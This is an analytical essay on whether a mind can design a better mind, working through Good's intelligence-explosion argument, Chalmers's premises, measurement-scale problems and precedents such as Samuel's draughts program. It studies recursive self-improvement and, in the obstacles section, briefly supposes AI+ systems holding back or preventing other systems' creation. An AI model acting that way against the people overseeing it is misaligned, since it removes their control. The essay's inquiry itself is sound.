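# Can a mind design a better mind? The intelligence explosion argument and the limits of human self-improvement

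## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a series of systems, each creating a more intelligent one, that ends far above human level. It would begin with a designer (a person, a team or a machine) making a successor, meaning either a new system or a changed version of the designer. If the successor is a better designer, it should be able to make something its maker could not have made, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the system it makes. The question is whether such a step can happen at all, and whether it can keep happening.

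The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added an argument about ever faster computers in 1985, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised "singularity" as a label for the subject. Most of the early discussion took place outside universities. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted this in *The Singularity* and set the argument out in numbered premises. By 2026, researchers at companies that build AI were writing about the subject too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), with authors from OpenAI and Anthropic among others, treats it as a matter for governments.

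### One step, a chain, an acceleration

People who argue about this question often treat three claims as one. The weakest is that a mind can make a better mind once. Human engineers might build a machine that is better than they are at research, but improvement could stop there, because the machine might find the next step at least as hard as they found theirs.

A further claim is that such steps form a chain, in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each has to be better at AI research than the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good's argument contains this claim only implicitly.

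The argument also claims that the chain speeds up, which repetition alone does not guarantee. If every generation takes five years to build and adds the same amount as the last, the chain may climb very high, but at a constant rate. Chalmers counts a chain that ends far above human level as a singularity in his core sense, whether or not it speeds up. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Two people who disagree about "the intelligence explosion" may therefore be disputing different claims, since a slow chain could meet only Chalmers's definition and a short burst that stalled early could meet only the newer one.

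"Speeding up" can refer to absolute or relative growth, a distinction Thorstad draws in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms and a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Exponential growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms but stays constant in relative terms. He also argues that a period of acceleration is much easier to believe in than acceleration that lasts while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude. World population, for example, grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Extrapolating a well-known 1960 model gave an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed.

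Most authors measure the speed of improvement against calendar time, but *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measures it against work. On its criterion, a system improves itself recursively only if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources, and only if such gains continue with later successors. Progress can speed up in calendar time even while each step takes more work than the last, because more workers have joined in or have better access to earlier results. Faster progress in AI is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the designers are getting better at designing.

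### What "more intelligent" has to mean

These claims make sense only if we can say that the successor is more intelligent than its maker. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems.

The best-known attempt at a universal measure comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) gives their formula as

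Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment in the set, V is how well the agent does in that environment, and w is the environment's weight in the total, which is greater for simpler environments. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use this score to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum with room above the human level. They add that they do not mean it literally and that a real system's abilities may be jagged, far above people's at one task and below them at another.

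When systems have jagged profiles, their ranking can depend on how each ability is weighted. Suppose one system scores 90 out of 100 at proving theorems and 30 at planning experiments, while another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the first leads by 60 to 55. If planning gets three quarters of the weight, the second leads by 57.5 to 45. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no principled choice of weights exists. There are so many goals and environments that any scheme for combining them has an equally plausible rival that ranks the same systems differently. They expect AI to remain "strange", mixing superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. Their view would complicate the intelligence explosion argument, because plotting intelligence against time requires a single scale for intelligence. The AI researcher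 Yann LeCun goes further and denies that even people have general intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that he was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports.

Some evidence points the other way. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 AI models with scores on the same five standard tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models and 10 tests.

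These are high figures, but I would not lean on them far.

Krakauer himself notes that early models are bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which inflates the correlations, and that developers train them on much the same text. The correlations may also be weakening. On four tests, one factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024. It accounted for 64 percent among four models from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, but four models are too few to establish a change.

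The argument can do without a single scale, though. Chalmers offers a version that needs only a specific capacity G, such as programming ability, where a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. If people can create a system with more G than they have themselves, then G will explode unless something intervenes, and so will any other capacity H that rises with it. A defender therefore needs separate evidence for each capacity that is supposed to rise with G. Skill at science may well rise with skill at programming, while wisdom may not. This version also answers much of the worry about weights, because a successor that beats its maker at every task involved in designing AI is the better designer however those tasks are weighted.

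### Four ways in which a mind can come about

Minds have so far come about by reproduction, which doesn't require parents to know anything about how brains work. A second possibility is to copy a brain by simulating it closely enough that the simulation behaves as the original would. Whoever does this would have to record the brain's parts and their connections in great detail, but in principle would not need to understand why that arrangement produces thought.

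Training or search requires a different kind of knowledge. The maker sets up a system that can vary, a way of scoring the results and a procedure that keeps what scores well. Chalmers lists machine learning and artificial evolution separately, but in both the maker specifies what counts as success and lets the procedure find the mechanism. In explicit design the maker writes the mechanism itself, rule by rule, as a programmer writes a tax calculator. Chalmers doubted in 2010 that explicit design would be the method that succeeds. Chalmers calls a method extendible if a maker can readily improve it to get a more intelligent result, and the four methods also differ in how extendible they are.

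A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People write the code for the network and for the training procedure that sets the weights. The weights start out random, so the network's output is noise at first. The procedure feeds in a stretch of text, and the network computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. It repeats this over a vast collection of books, web pages and source code. In later rounds, the model may attempt problems in mathematics or programming, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like those that passed a check more likely.

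Engineers don't write the rules a model uses to translate a letter or find a bug, and an engineer who opens the file of weights sees only numbers. But that file and the code that runs it are all anyone needs to make an exact copy of the model, which nobody can do with a person.

### Changing oneself and building a successor

"Self-improvement" suggests a mind modifying itself, and some of the theory describes that. The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. But a system can also build something new instead of changing itself. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for both, and for cases where people still do almost all of the work.

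For a person, changing oneself is very different from building a new mind, because a person has only one brain and has to keep using it while altering it. A program can copy itself, change the copy, test it and delete it if the change was bad, so for software there is little difference between a changed self and a new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the improvement loop can also extend beyond one machine, running through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and the computers they all use.

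Improvement is recursive when it makes a system better at improving itself further. A student who memorises a poem only knows one more poem, while one who learns a better way of memorising will learn the next poem faster. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI, between a system that keeps updating its memory or skills under a fixed rule and one whose changes alter how it makes later changes. Even the second kind may not be enough for the intelligence explosion argument, because a system could keep rewriting its own method of improvement without getting any better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses a distinction from Duan and colleagues between structural recursion, where a revision governs the next round of improvement, and effective recursion, where it produces better successors on a comparable budget, as judged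 by an independent assessment.

### The individual and the population

People today can build things that nobody could build in 1500, and differences in their brains probably explain little of this. They have more colleagues, better instruments and five more centuries of written results. This is improvement of a population together with its tools, and it can be large even when the individual members change little.

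It also makes "human level" change over time. Genewein and colleagues note that people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, they require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

AI systems can also improve as a population, and much faster, because they can be copied. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute (processing power) could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. This increase would not require any system to be more intelligent than the last. Ord criticises several recent mathematical models on the same grounds, saying that they describe a "labour explosion"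 because they track how cheaply AI can do research of a fixed quality. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since a large workforce could also work on making more intelligent systems.

The distinction matters for the first step of the chain because large teams designed all of the leading AI models, using software libraries, earlier models and a century of published mathematics. A machine that surpassed each of its engineers individually could still be a worse designer than the company that employed them. To continue the chain alone, it would have to outdo the whole company and its tools.

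## Good's argument and its exact form

Good made the argument in print three times in six years, with important differences between the versions. The earliest comes from a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, while he was working for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) mostly discusses the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and how closely a thinking machine ought to resemble a brain. In one short passage, Good adds that once a good enough machine exists, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He predicts that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology and that people will no longer need to work.

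Good left open what the machine has to be good enough at, and how much better the next one would be. But he did sketch in the lecture what self-improvement might involve. He counts a system as learning if it changes its procedure in the light of experience and the changes tend to be improvements. He calls the procedure that makes these changes type II. A system can also learn to improve its type II procedure, and so on at higher levels.

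### From a lizard to a Newton

Good's second version, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes a route to the first machine. He points out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but creatures of human form account for only about a million of those years. So the hard part may be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. For many times the cost of the lizard, engineers could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton or better. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

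The reasoning from evolution is weak because natural selection is not directed at producing mathematicians. The time between the first lizards and the first people is therefore a poor guide to how long engineers would need.

Good was also less certain in 1962 than his most famous sentences suggest. In a note he wonders whether a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, would be impossible to organise, much as a business or a country can be too large. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he would look to the selective breeding of people instead, but he thinks it "odds on" that there is no ceiling. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The explosion in this essay is in science. By "explosive" Good means far faster than has ever happened in any science, which a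 single generation of very able machines might be enough to achieve.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". He concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge includes this condition when he quotes Good in his essay *Technological Singularity*, while Chalmers omits it from his quotation.

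In the 1965 paper, Good also makes a new claim about cost. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a person, because it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gives no calculation for the factor of two, but his argument depends on some claim like it, because a machine that only equals people is not ultraintelligent by his definition.

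### The missing step

Good says that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines", which could mean better than the machines people can design or better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies the first claim but not the second, which an intelligence explosion requires.

Let I(x) be the intelligence of a designer x, and let D(x) be its design capacity, the intelligence of the best system that x can create. Good's definition implies that D(machine) is greater than D(people), but the explosion requires D(machine) to be greater than I(machine).

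Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and can build systems up to 120. They then find an alien machine with an intelligence of 200, which can build systems up to 150. The machine surpasses people at everything, including design, so it is ultraintelligent in Good's sense. But it can't build anything as intelligent as itself, so there is no intelligence explosion.

Chalmers closes the gap by asking where the machine came from. If people designed it, their design capacity must have been at least as high as the machine's intelligence. The machine is a better designer than they are, so its own design capacity is higher still:

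D(machine) > D(people) ≥ I(machine)

People who have built a machine with an intelligence of 200 can design machines at least that intelligent. A machine that is better than they are at design must therefore be able to create one with an intelligence above 200. This reasoning fails for the alien machine only because people did not make it.

The step is valid as long as "people" refers to the same designers throughout. Good compares the machine with an individual, "any man however clever", but if a company built the machine, the machine has to surpass the company.

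"Better at designing" also has to mean being able to reach a higher level. A builder who can put up the same bridge in half the time has improved, but still can't span a wider river. A machine that designed systems faster and more cheaply than people do, but no better, would be very useful but would not prove the inequality. Evidence that an AI system does research quickly therefore supports the argument less directly than evidence that it finds designs its makers could not have found.

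### Is the conclusion hidden in the definition?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a more basic complaint in *The New Yorker* in 2021. According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity: Can Computers Make Themselves Smarter?*, he considers the idea of a singularity similar to an ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from a definition of God. Anselm of Canterbury gave the classic version in the eleventh century. He defined God as the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that God must exist in reality because a being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind.

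Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine supports only the conditional claim that if such a machine exists, it can design better machines than people can. He did not conclude from the definition that there will be one. Similarly, someone can define a unicorn as a horse with a horn and infer that every unicorn has a horn, without implying that any unicorns exist.

Good treats whether anyone will build the machine as a separate question. In the conclusions of the 1965 paper, which he labels as mostly his own opinions, he calls it "more probable than not" that someone will build it within the twentieth century. He expects a very large artificial neural network to play a part. His date was wrong, as was his guess of 1978 in the earlier essay, but he would not have needed a date or a probability if he were offering a proof by definition.

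The charge is partly right, though. Because Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, a machine that beat people at everything except design would not count as ultraintelligent. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore the better designer by definition, and the difficulty is whether such a machine is possible. Good also wrote "unquestionably" where he needed an argument, which Chalmers had to supply.

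Chiang also doubts that anyone can keep optimising a system for every possible situation at once, and he takes an intelligence explosion to imply that such optimisation has essentially no limit. This objection would count more against an endless explosion than against one that stops far above human level, which is all that Chalmers wants to establish.

A teacher in the audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a better test of the argument's form. A superteacher is someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers tells the story in his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper and suggests two places where the parallel argument could fail. Extending ordinary training may not be enough to produce a superteacher. And a teacher who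 is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, because the pupils' brains also limit how much they improve. Good's argument needs a reason, beyond its form, to think that designing machines differs from teaching in both respects.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers therefore writes the argument out so that an opponent has to say which part is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

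1. Before long, there will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, then soon after there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, then soon after there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition this narrow, because counting anything that prevents an explosion as a defeater would make his claim trivially true.

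The timing is part of the claim. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because human culture and the trend behind rising test scores would greatly increase intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that these could not plausibly produce, within centuries, a gap like the one between people and mice.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would be AI. "Intelligence" here refers only to behaviour, so the argument can hold even if the simulation is not conscious. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who asks how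 hard it is to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so human existence may be weak evidence about the difficulty. Chalmers accepted that this raises enough doubt to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the simulation argument.

The extension premise assumes that human-level AI will be built by an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved. Most ways of making software are extendible, so whoever reaches human level this way should soon get beyond it. This reasoning serves the same purpose as Good's "double the cost" but is more modest, since it needs only a small improvement.

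Good's own reasoning, with the missing step added, is the case for the amplification premise.

### The induction over generations

Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Define AIₙ₊₁ as a system that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. Chalmers argues by mathematical induction that there is an AI₁, and that if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁. So the series continues, and enough steps of δ add up to AI++.

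The argument rests mostly on definitions, except in the middle step, which depends on the claim about the world that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its creator can create. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. In general terms, it holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

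If AI₀ scores 100 and AI₁ scores 110, then δ is 10. AI₀ created AI₁, so the best system AI₀ can create scores at least 110. By the proportionality thesis, the best system AI₁ can create scores at least 10 points higher than that, so at least 120. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can create a system that scores at least 130. Each application repeats the step missing from Good's argument, with the previous machine in place of people.

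Equal steps may take a long time to add up. At 10 points a generation, getting from 100 to 10,000 takes 990 generations. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio instead and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If each generation is 1.1 times as intelligent as the last, the number of generations n has to satisfy

1.1ⁿ ≥ 100, so n ≥ log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3

The forty-ninth generation is the first to pass the mark, at about 107 times the starting level. With a ratio of 1.01 it would take 463 generations, and with a ratio of 2 only seven. The calculation gives no dates because it doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. For the argument to work at a ratio of 1.1, the thesis has to hold for only about 49 generations of one suitable kind of system, not for every possible system or without end.

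The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. If each gain were half the last, for instance, intelligence would level off. Chalmers answered that his definition excludes such a series, since every step has to be at least δ. This is true, but the definition doesn't show that designers can keep taking steps of that size, which is what McDermott's example puts in doubt. Answering him requires the proportionality thesis, which itself needs support.

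Chalmers argues that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This example gives the thesis limited support, because the thesis concerns designers who create better designers, and Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing. Similarly, an outstanding engineer can produce much better bridges than an average one without producing any better engineers.

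He admitted he had no knockdown argument and thought the success of his case might depend largely on this thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to addressing it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Yudkowsky begins from Good's paragraph and treats the explosion as a matter of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself.

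### The version without "intelligence"

Chalmers also formally states the version that needs only a single capacity, G, and this shows more precisely what an explosion requires.

For any system x, G(x) is how much of the capacity x has, and G′(x) is the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates. If G is programming ability, G′(x) measures how good a programmer x can build. A system's G can increase without an increase in its G′. Its improvement would be recursive, in the sense that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Yudkowsky, only if its G′ increased.

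G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if two conditions hold. First, G′(people) must be greater than G(people), so that people can create something with more G than they have. Secondly, among the systems that descend from people in this way, a higher G must bring an at least proportionate rise in G′. For any two such systems a and b, if G(a) is greater than G(b), then

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

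Let δ now be the ratio of AI₁'s capacity to people's, G(AI₁) / G(people). By the second condition, G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(people). People created AI₁, so G′(people) is at least G(AI₁). Therefore G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G(AI₁), which means AI₁ can create a system with at least δ times its own capacity. That system can do the same, and so on, which produces the explosion.

The first condition can hold even when the second fails. Suppose people score 100 at programming and can build a machine that scores 110, which can in turn build one that scores 112. The first condition holds, and the first machine has even built a better programmer than itself. But its G is 10 percent higher than people's, while its G′ is less than 2 percent higher, so the second condition fails. Someone who saw only these two machines might well conclude that the explosion had begun.

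The other capacity, H, the one people care about, does not have to rise in proportion to G, as long as each level of H can be reached with a high enough level of G. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, the worked example would take 73 generations instead of 49.

The argument may not need even that much. Chalmers remarks that being better at design probably doesn't make a system happier, but that a better designer may be more able to create happy systems. An explosion in design capacity could then bring an explosion in happiness, if the designers chose to use their ability that way.

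In this version, the chain could also start with a system much less intelligent overall than people, as long as that system could create a better one and the capacity to do so grew along the way. Chalmers thought that people were the clearest case of a system that could do this, and that it was not obvious that anything less intelligent could.

### Changing the scale

Even a sound induction can lose its force if someone measures intelligence on a different scale. Many scales put the same systems in the same order. Taking the logarithm of every score, for example, preserves the order but changes the distances and ratios between scores.

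The table shows the series from the worked example on three scales. On the first, the score starts at 100 and is multiplied by 1.1 at each step. The second is the base-10 logarithm of the first. The third is x/(x + 100), where x is the score on the first scale, so it always stays below 1.

| Generation | First scale | Logarithm | Bounded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 110 | 2.04 | 0.52 |
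| 20 | 673 | 2.83 | 0.87 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 4.03 | 0.99 |

Every column describes the same machines. Their intelligence explodes on the first scale, rises by the same small amount each generation on the second, and grows ever more slowly on the third, almost to a stop. If AI++ means 100 times the human score, the series reaches it in 49 generations on the first scale, in 4,784 on the second, and never on the third.

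Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails. He would restrict the argument to measures that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence well enough for "far greater than human" to keep its ordinary meaning.

Intuition may not be adequate for this. By his own definition, AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. We can arbitrarily score the mouse at 1 and the person at 100. If the gap is a difference, AI++ starts at 199, and the series reaches it in eight generations. If the gap is a ratio, AI++ starts at 10,000, and the series takes 49 generations. Most people have no settled view on whether the gap between a mouse and a person is a difference or a ratio.

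The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection, that any measure people devise will be too centred on human beings. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That is fair, but it doesn't settle what scale to use, because people can care about an ability that has no natural unit.

Some of the argument survives every change of this kind. Whether a machine can create something more intelligent than itself depends only on which of the two systems ranks higher. The same is true of the missing step in Good's argument and of the claim that each generation is more intelligent than the last. The claims about amounts may not survive, namely that the gains are proportionate, that the series ends far above human level and that it speeds up.

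One way to protect those claims is to state them in terms of what systems do. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, which would be significant whatever scale is used to measure intelligence. Another way is to model a quantity that already has a unit, as economists do when they track the computational efficiency of AI. Ord notes that this avoids the difficult problem of measuring intelligence, but it models only the labour explosion described earlier.

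### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers sums up his analysis as self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation, and each part can fail. He calls the failures structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Divided a little further, they come to six:

- People are already at or near the highest level of intelligence that is possible (structural).
- Higher levels are possible, but people can't create anything more intelligent than themselves (structural).
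- People can create something more intelligent, but the gains shrink in later generations (structural).
- Some capacity amplifies itself, but the abilities that people care about do not rise with it (correlation).
- A disaster or a shortage of resources stops a designer that could have gone on (manifestation).
- Designers that could go on do not want to, or someone prevents them (manifestation).

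Chalmers finds it implausible that human intelligence is at an upper limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach one. He thinks that people's ability to program and to simulate physical systems gives some reason to believe they can take the first step of designing a mind better than their own. He regards shrinking gains from one step to the next as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

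A related worry is that a series of small improvements could end on a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse although much better systems exist. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in so many ways that a dead end in all of them is less likely. He adds that a designer, unlike evolution, can identify a promising kind of system quite different from the current one and build it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping".

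He leaves correlation as an open question, but suspects that enough abilities will rise together to make any explosion an interesting one.

Resource shortages are hard to classify as either structural or manifestation obstacles. Suppose that an AI system could work out the design of its successor but had no chips on which to train it. It might lack the capacity to create a successor, which would count against the proportionality thesis. Or it might have the capacity but lack the opportunity, in which case the thesis would stand and "absent defeaters" would cover the failure. Chalmers says that the distinction matters little for his purposes. It matters more for a forecast, because an argument that sets shortages aside can be sound even if shortages prevent every explosion. He observes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expects foreseeable supplies of energy to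 last for many generations of AI+.

He thought motives were the most likely cause of failure. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent such research, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build AI+ first. AI+ systems might also choose not to create successors, or might stop others from creating them.

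A defender can answer that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better systems would be enough to keep the chain going. Chalmers allows that this may well be correct if that system comes first, but any that came before it may be able to hold it back.

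## Can anything make something better than itself?

Good's argument fails at its first step if nothing can create a thing more intelligent than itself. People defended that view long before computers, and some later arguments for it are mathematical.

The classic premise comes from René Descartes, who wrote in the third of his *Meditations* (1641) that the total cause of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself, so heat can come only from something at least as perfect as heat. He used this to argue for the existence of God. He had an idea of an infinite being, and since he was finite, he thought only such a being could have given it to him. If the premise also holds for intelligence, a machine can have no more of it than its makers had.

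One objection that Descartes printed with the book was that sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants, although none of the three is alive. He replied that if animals have some perfection that lifeless matter lacks, then sun, rain and earth are not their total cause. This reply saves the maxim but makes it a weak objection to Good's argument. The total cause of a chess program's skill includes the programmer, the games it learned from and the computer that worked through millions of positions, so the maxim doesn't require the programmer alone to have as much skill as the program.

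In 1843, Ada Lovelace raised an objection specific to machines in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him. He thought the objection rested on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. A programmer can specify every step of a search for the millionth prime number without knowing that it is 15,485,863.

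Surprising people doesn't make a machine better than them, though, since a broken calculator can also surprise its owner. Turing had a better answer in his proposal for building a thinking machine, which Yampolskiy (2015) quotes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Turing suggested that people could program something like a child's mind, with little mechanism in it, and then educate it, rather than program an adult mind. The programmer would tell the machine how to learn, but might not know most of what it learned.

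### A player that beats its designer

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1950 that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer" (reprinted in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, 1950). He added that the designer could always weaken the program. A machine can win just by calculating faster and more accurately than the person who chose its strategy.

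In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a chess machine could develop a better strategy than any its designer had thought of if it varied its play at random and kept what worked, much as natural selection does with organisms.

Suppose a chess program has 20 settings, each with a good value and a bad one, and its designer doesn't know which is which. Guessing all 20 at once would take about a million attempts on average, because there are 2²⁰ combinations. But if each setting helps or hurts regardless of the others, the program can test them one at a time, playing many games with each value and keeping the better one, which takes only 20 comparisons. The designer needs only enough knowledge of chess to tell who has won, which a beginner has.

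Random variation is easy to produce, so the argument depends on having a good test of which variants are better. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) applies this to language models. If a successor learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training yields a copy of the predecessor, and there is no reason to expect the differences introduced by imperfect training to be improvements. If the same family of models also sets the target and judges the results, a rising score may reflect only closer agreement among those models.

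Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a practical case by 1959, in the game of draughts (checkers in America). His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a formula of the form

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the position, such as control of the centre, and each w is that feature's weight. Samuel listed 38 features he thought were relevant to good play. The program chose 16 of them at a time and set their weights.

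Samuel's program learned by playing against a copy of itself. When looking ahead scored a position differently from the formula alone, the program adjusted the formula's weights to bring the two scores closer. The copy kept its weights fixed during a game and adopted the program's weights if the program won. Samuel also tried a simpler method, storing positions along with their scores. If a three-move search reached a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead.

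Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of machine time, the program could play better than the person who wrote it. It never became a great player. It won a much publicised game against the American player Robert Nealey in 1962, but in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world title.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines can exceed the limitations of their designers. He compared game-playing machines to expert but limited human players, who rely on incomplete evaluations of a position. Samuel disagreed in print, insisting that a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Whether that was true of his own program, which could beat him, depends on what counts as putting something in. Samuel had supplied the rules, the list of features and the procedure for learning,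 but not the weights, because he didn't know what they should be. Without good weights, the program would have played badly.

Being better than Samuel at draughts did not make the program any better at writing draughts programs. Even a program that works on other programs may not be able to improve itself much. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes code run faster and is then applied to its own code. It might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and soon nothing, because it is only getting faster at applying the same tricks.

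### Von Neumann's threshold

Factories are more complicated than the cars they make. A machine that builds another seems to need the whole plan of its product plus the equipment to carry it out, so each generation should be simpler than the last. John von Neumann took up this problem in lectures in the late 1940s, which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann accepted that simple machines degenerate in this way, but he thought that machines above a "critical size" of complexity could produce others more complex and more capable than themselves.

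His argument uses the design for a self-reproducing machine that *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes. Part A builds whatever machine a coded description specifies, part B copies descriptions, and part C controls the other two. The machine also carries a description of A, B and C. To reproduce, it copies this description, builds a new A, B and C from it, and gives the new machine the copy.

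The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Copying the description avoids an infinite regress. If the machine had to build the description from instructions too, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, though von Neumann gave his lectures before anyone knew its structure.

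If the machine also has a part D that does some other job, a random error might change the description of D. The offspring then gets a different part, D′, and passes the altered description to its own offspring. The line continues because A, B and C still work, whereas an error in one of those would probably end it. What A builds depends on the description it gets, so with a longer description it can build a machine more complex than itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that could perform useful tasks as well as reproduce, and whose tasks could become more complex as the machines evolved.

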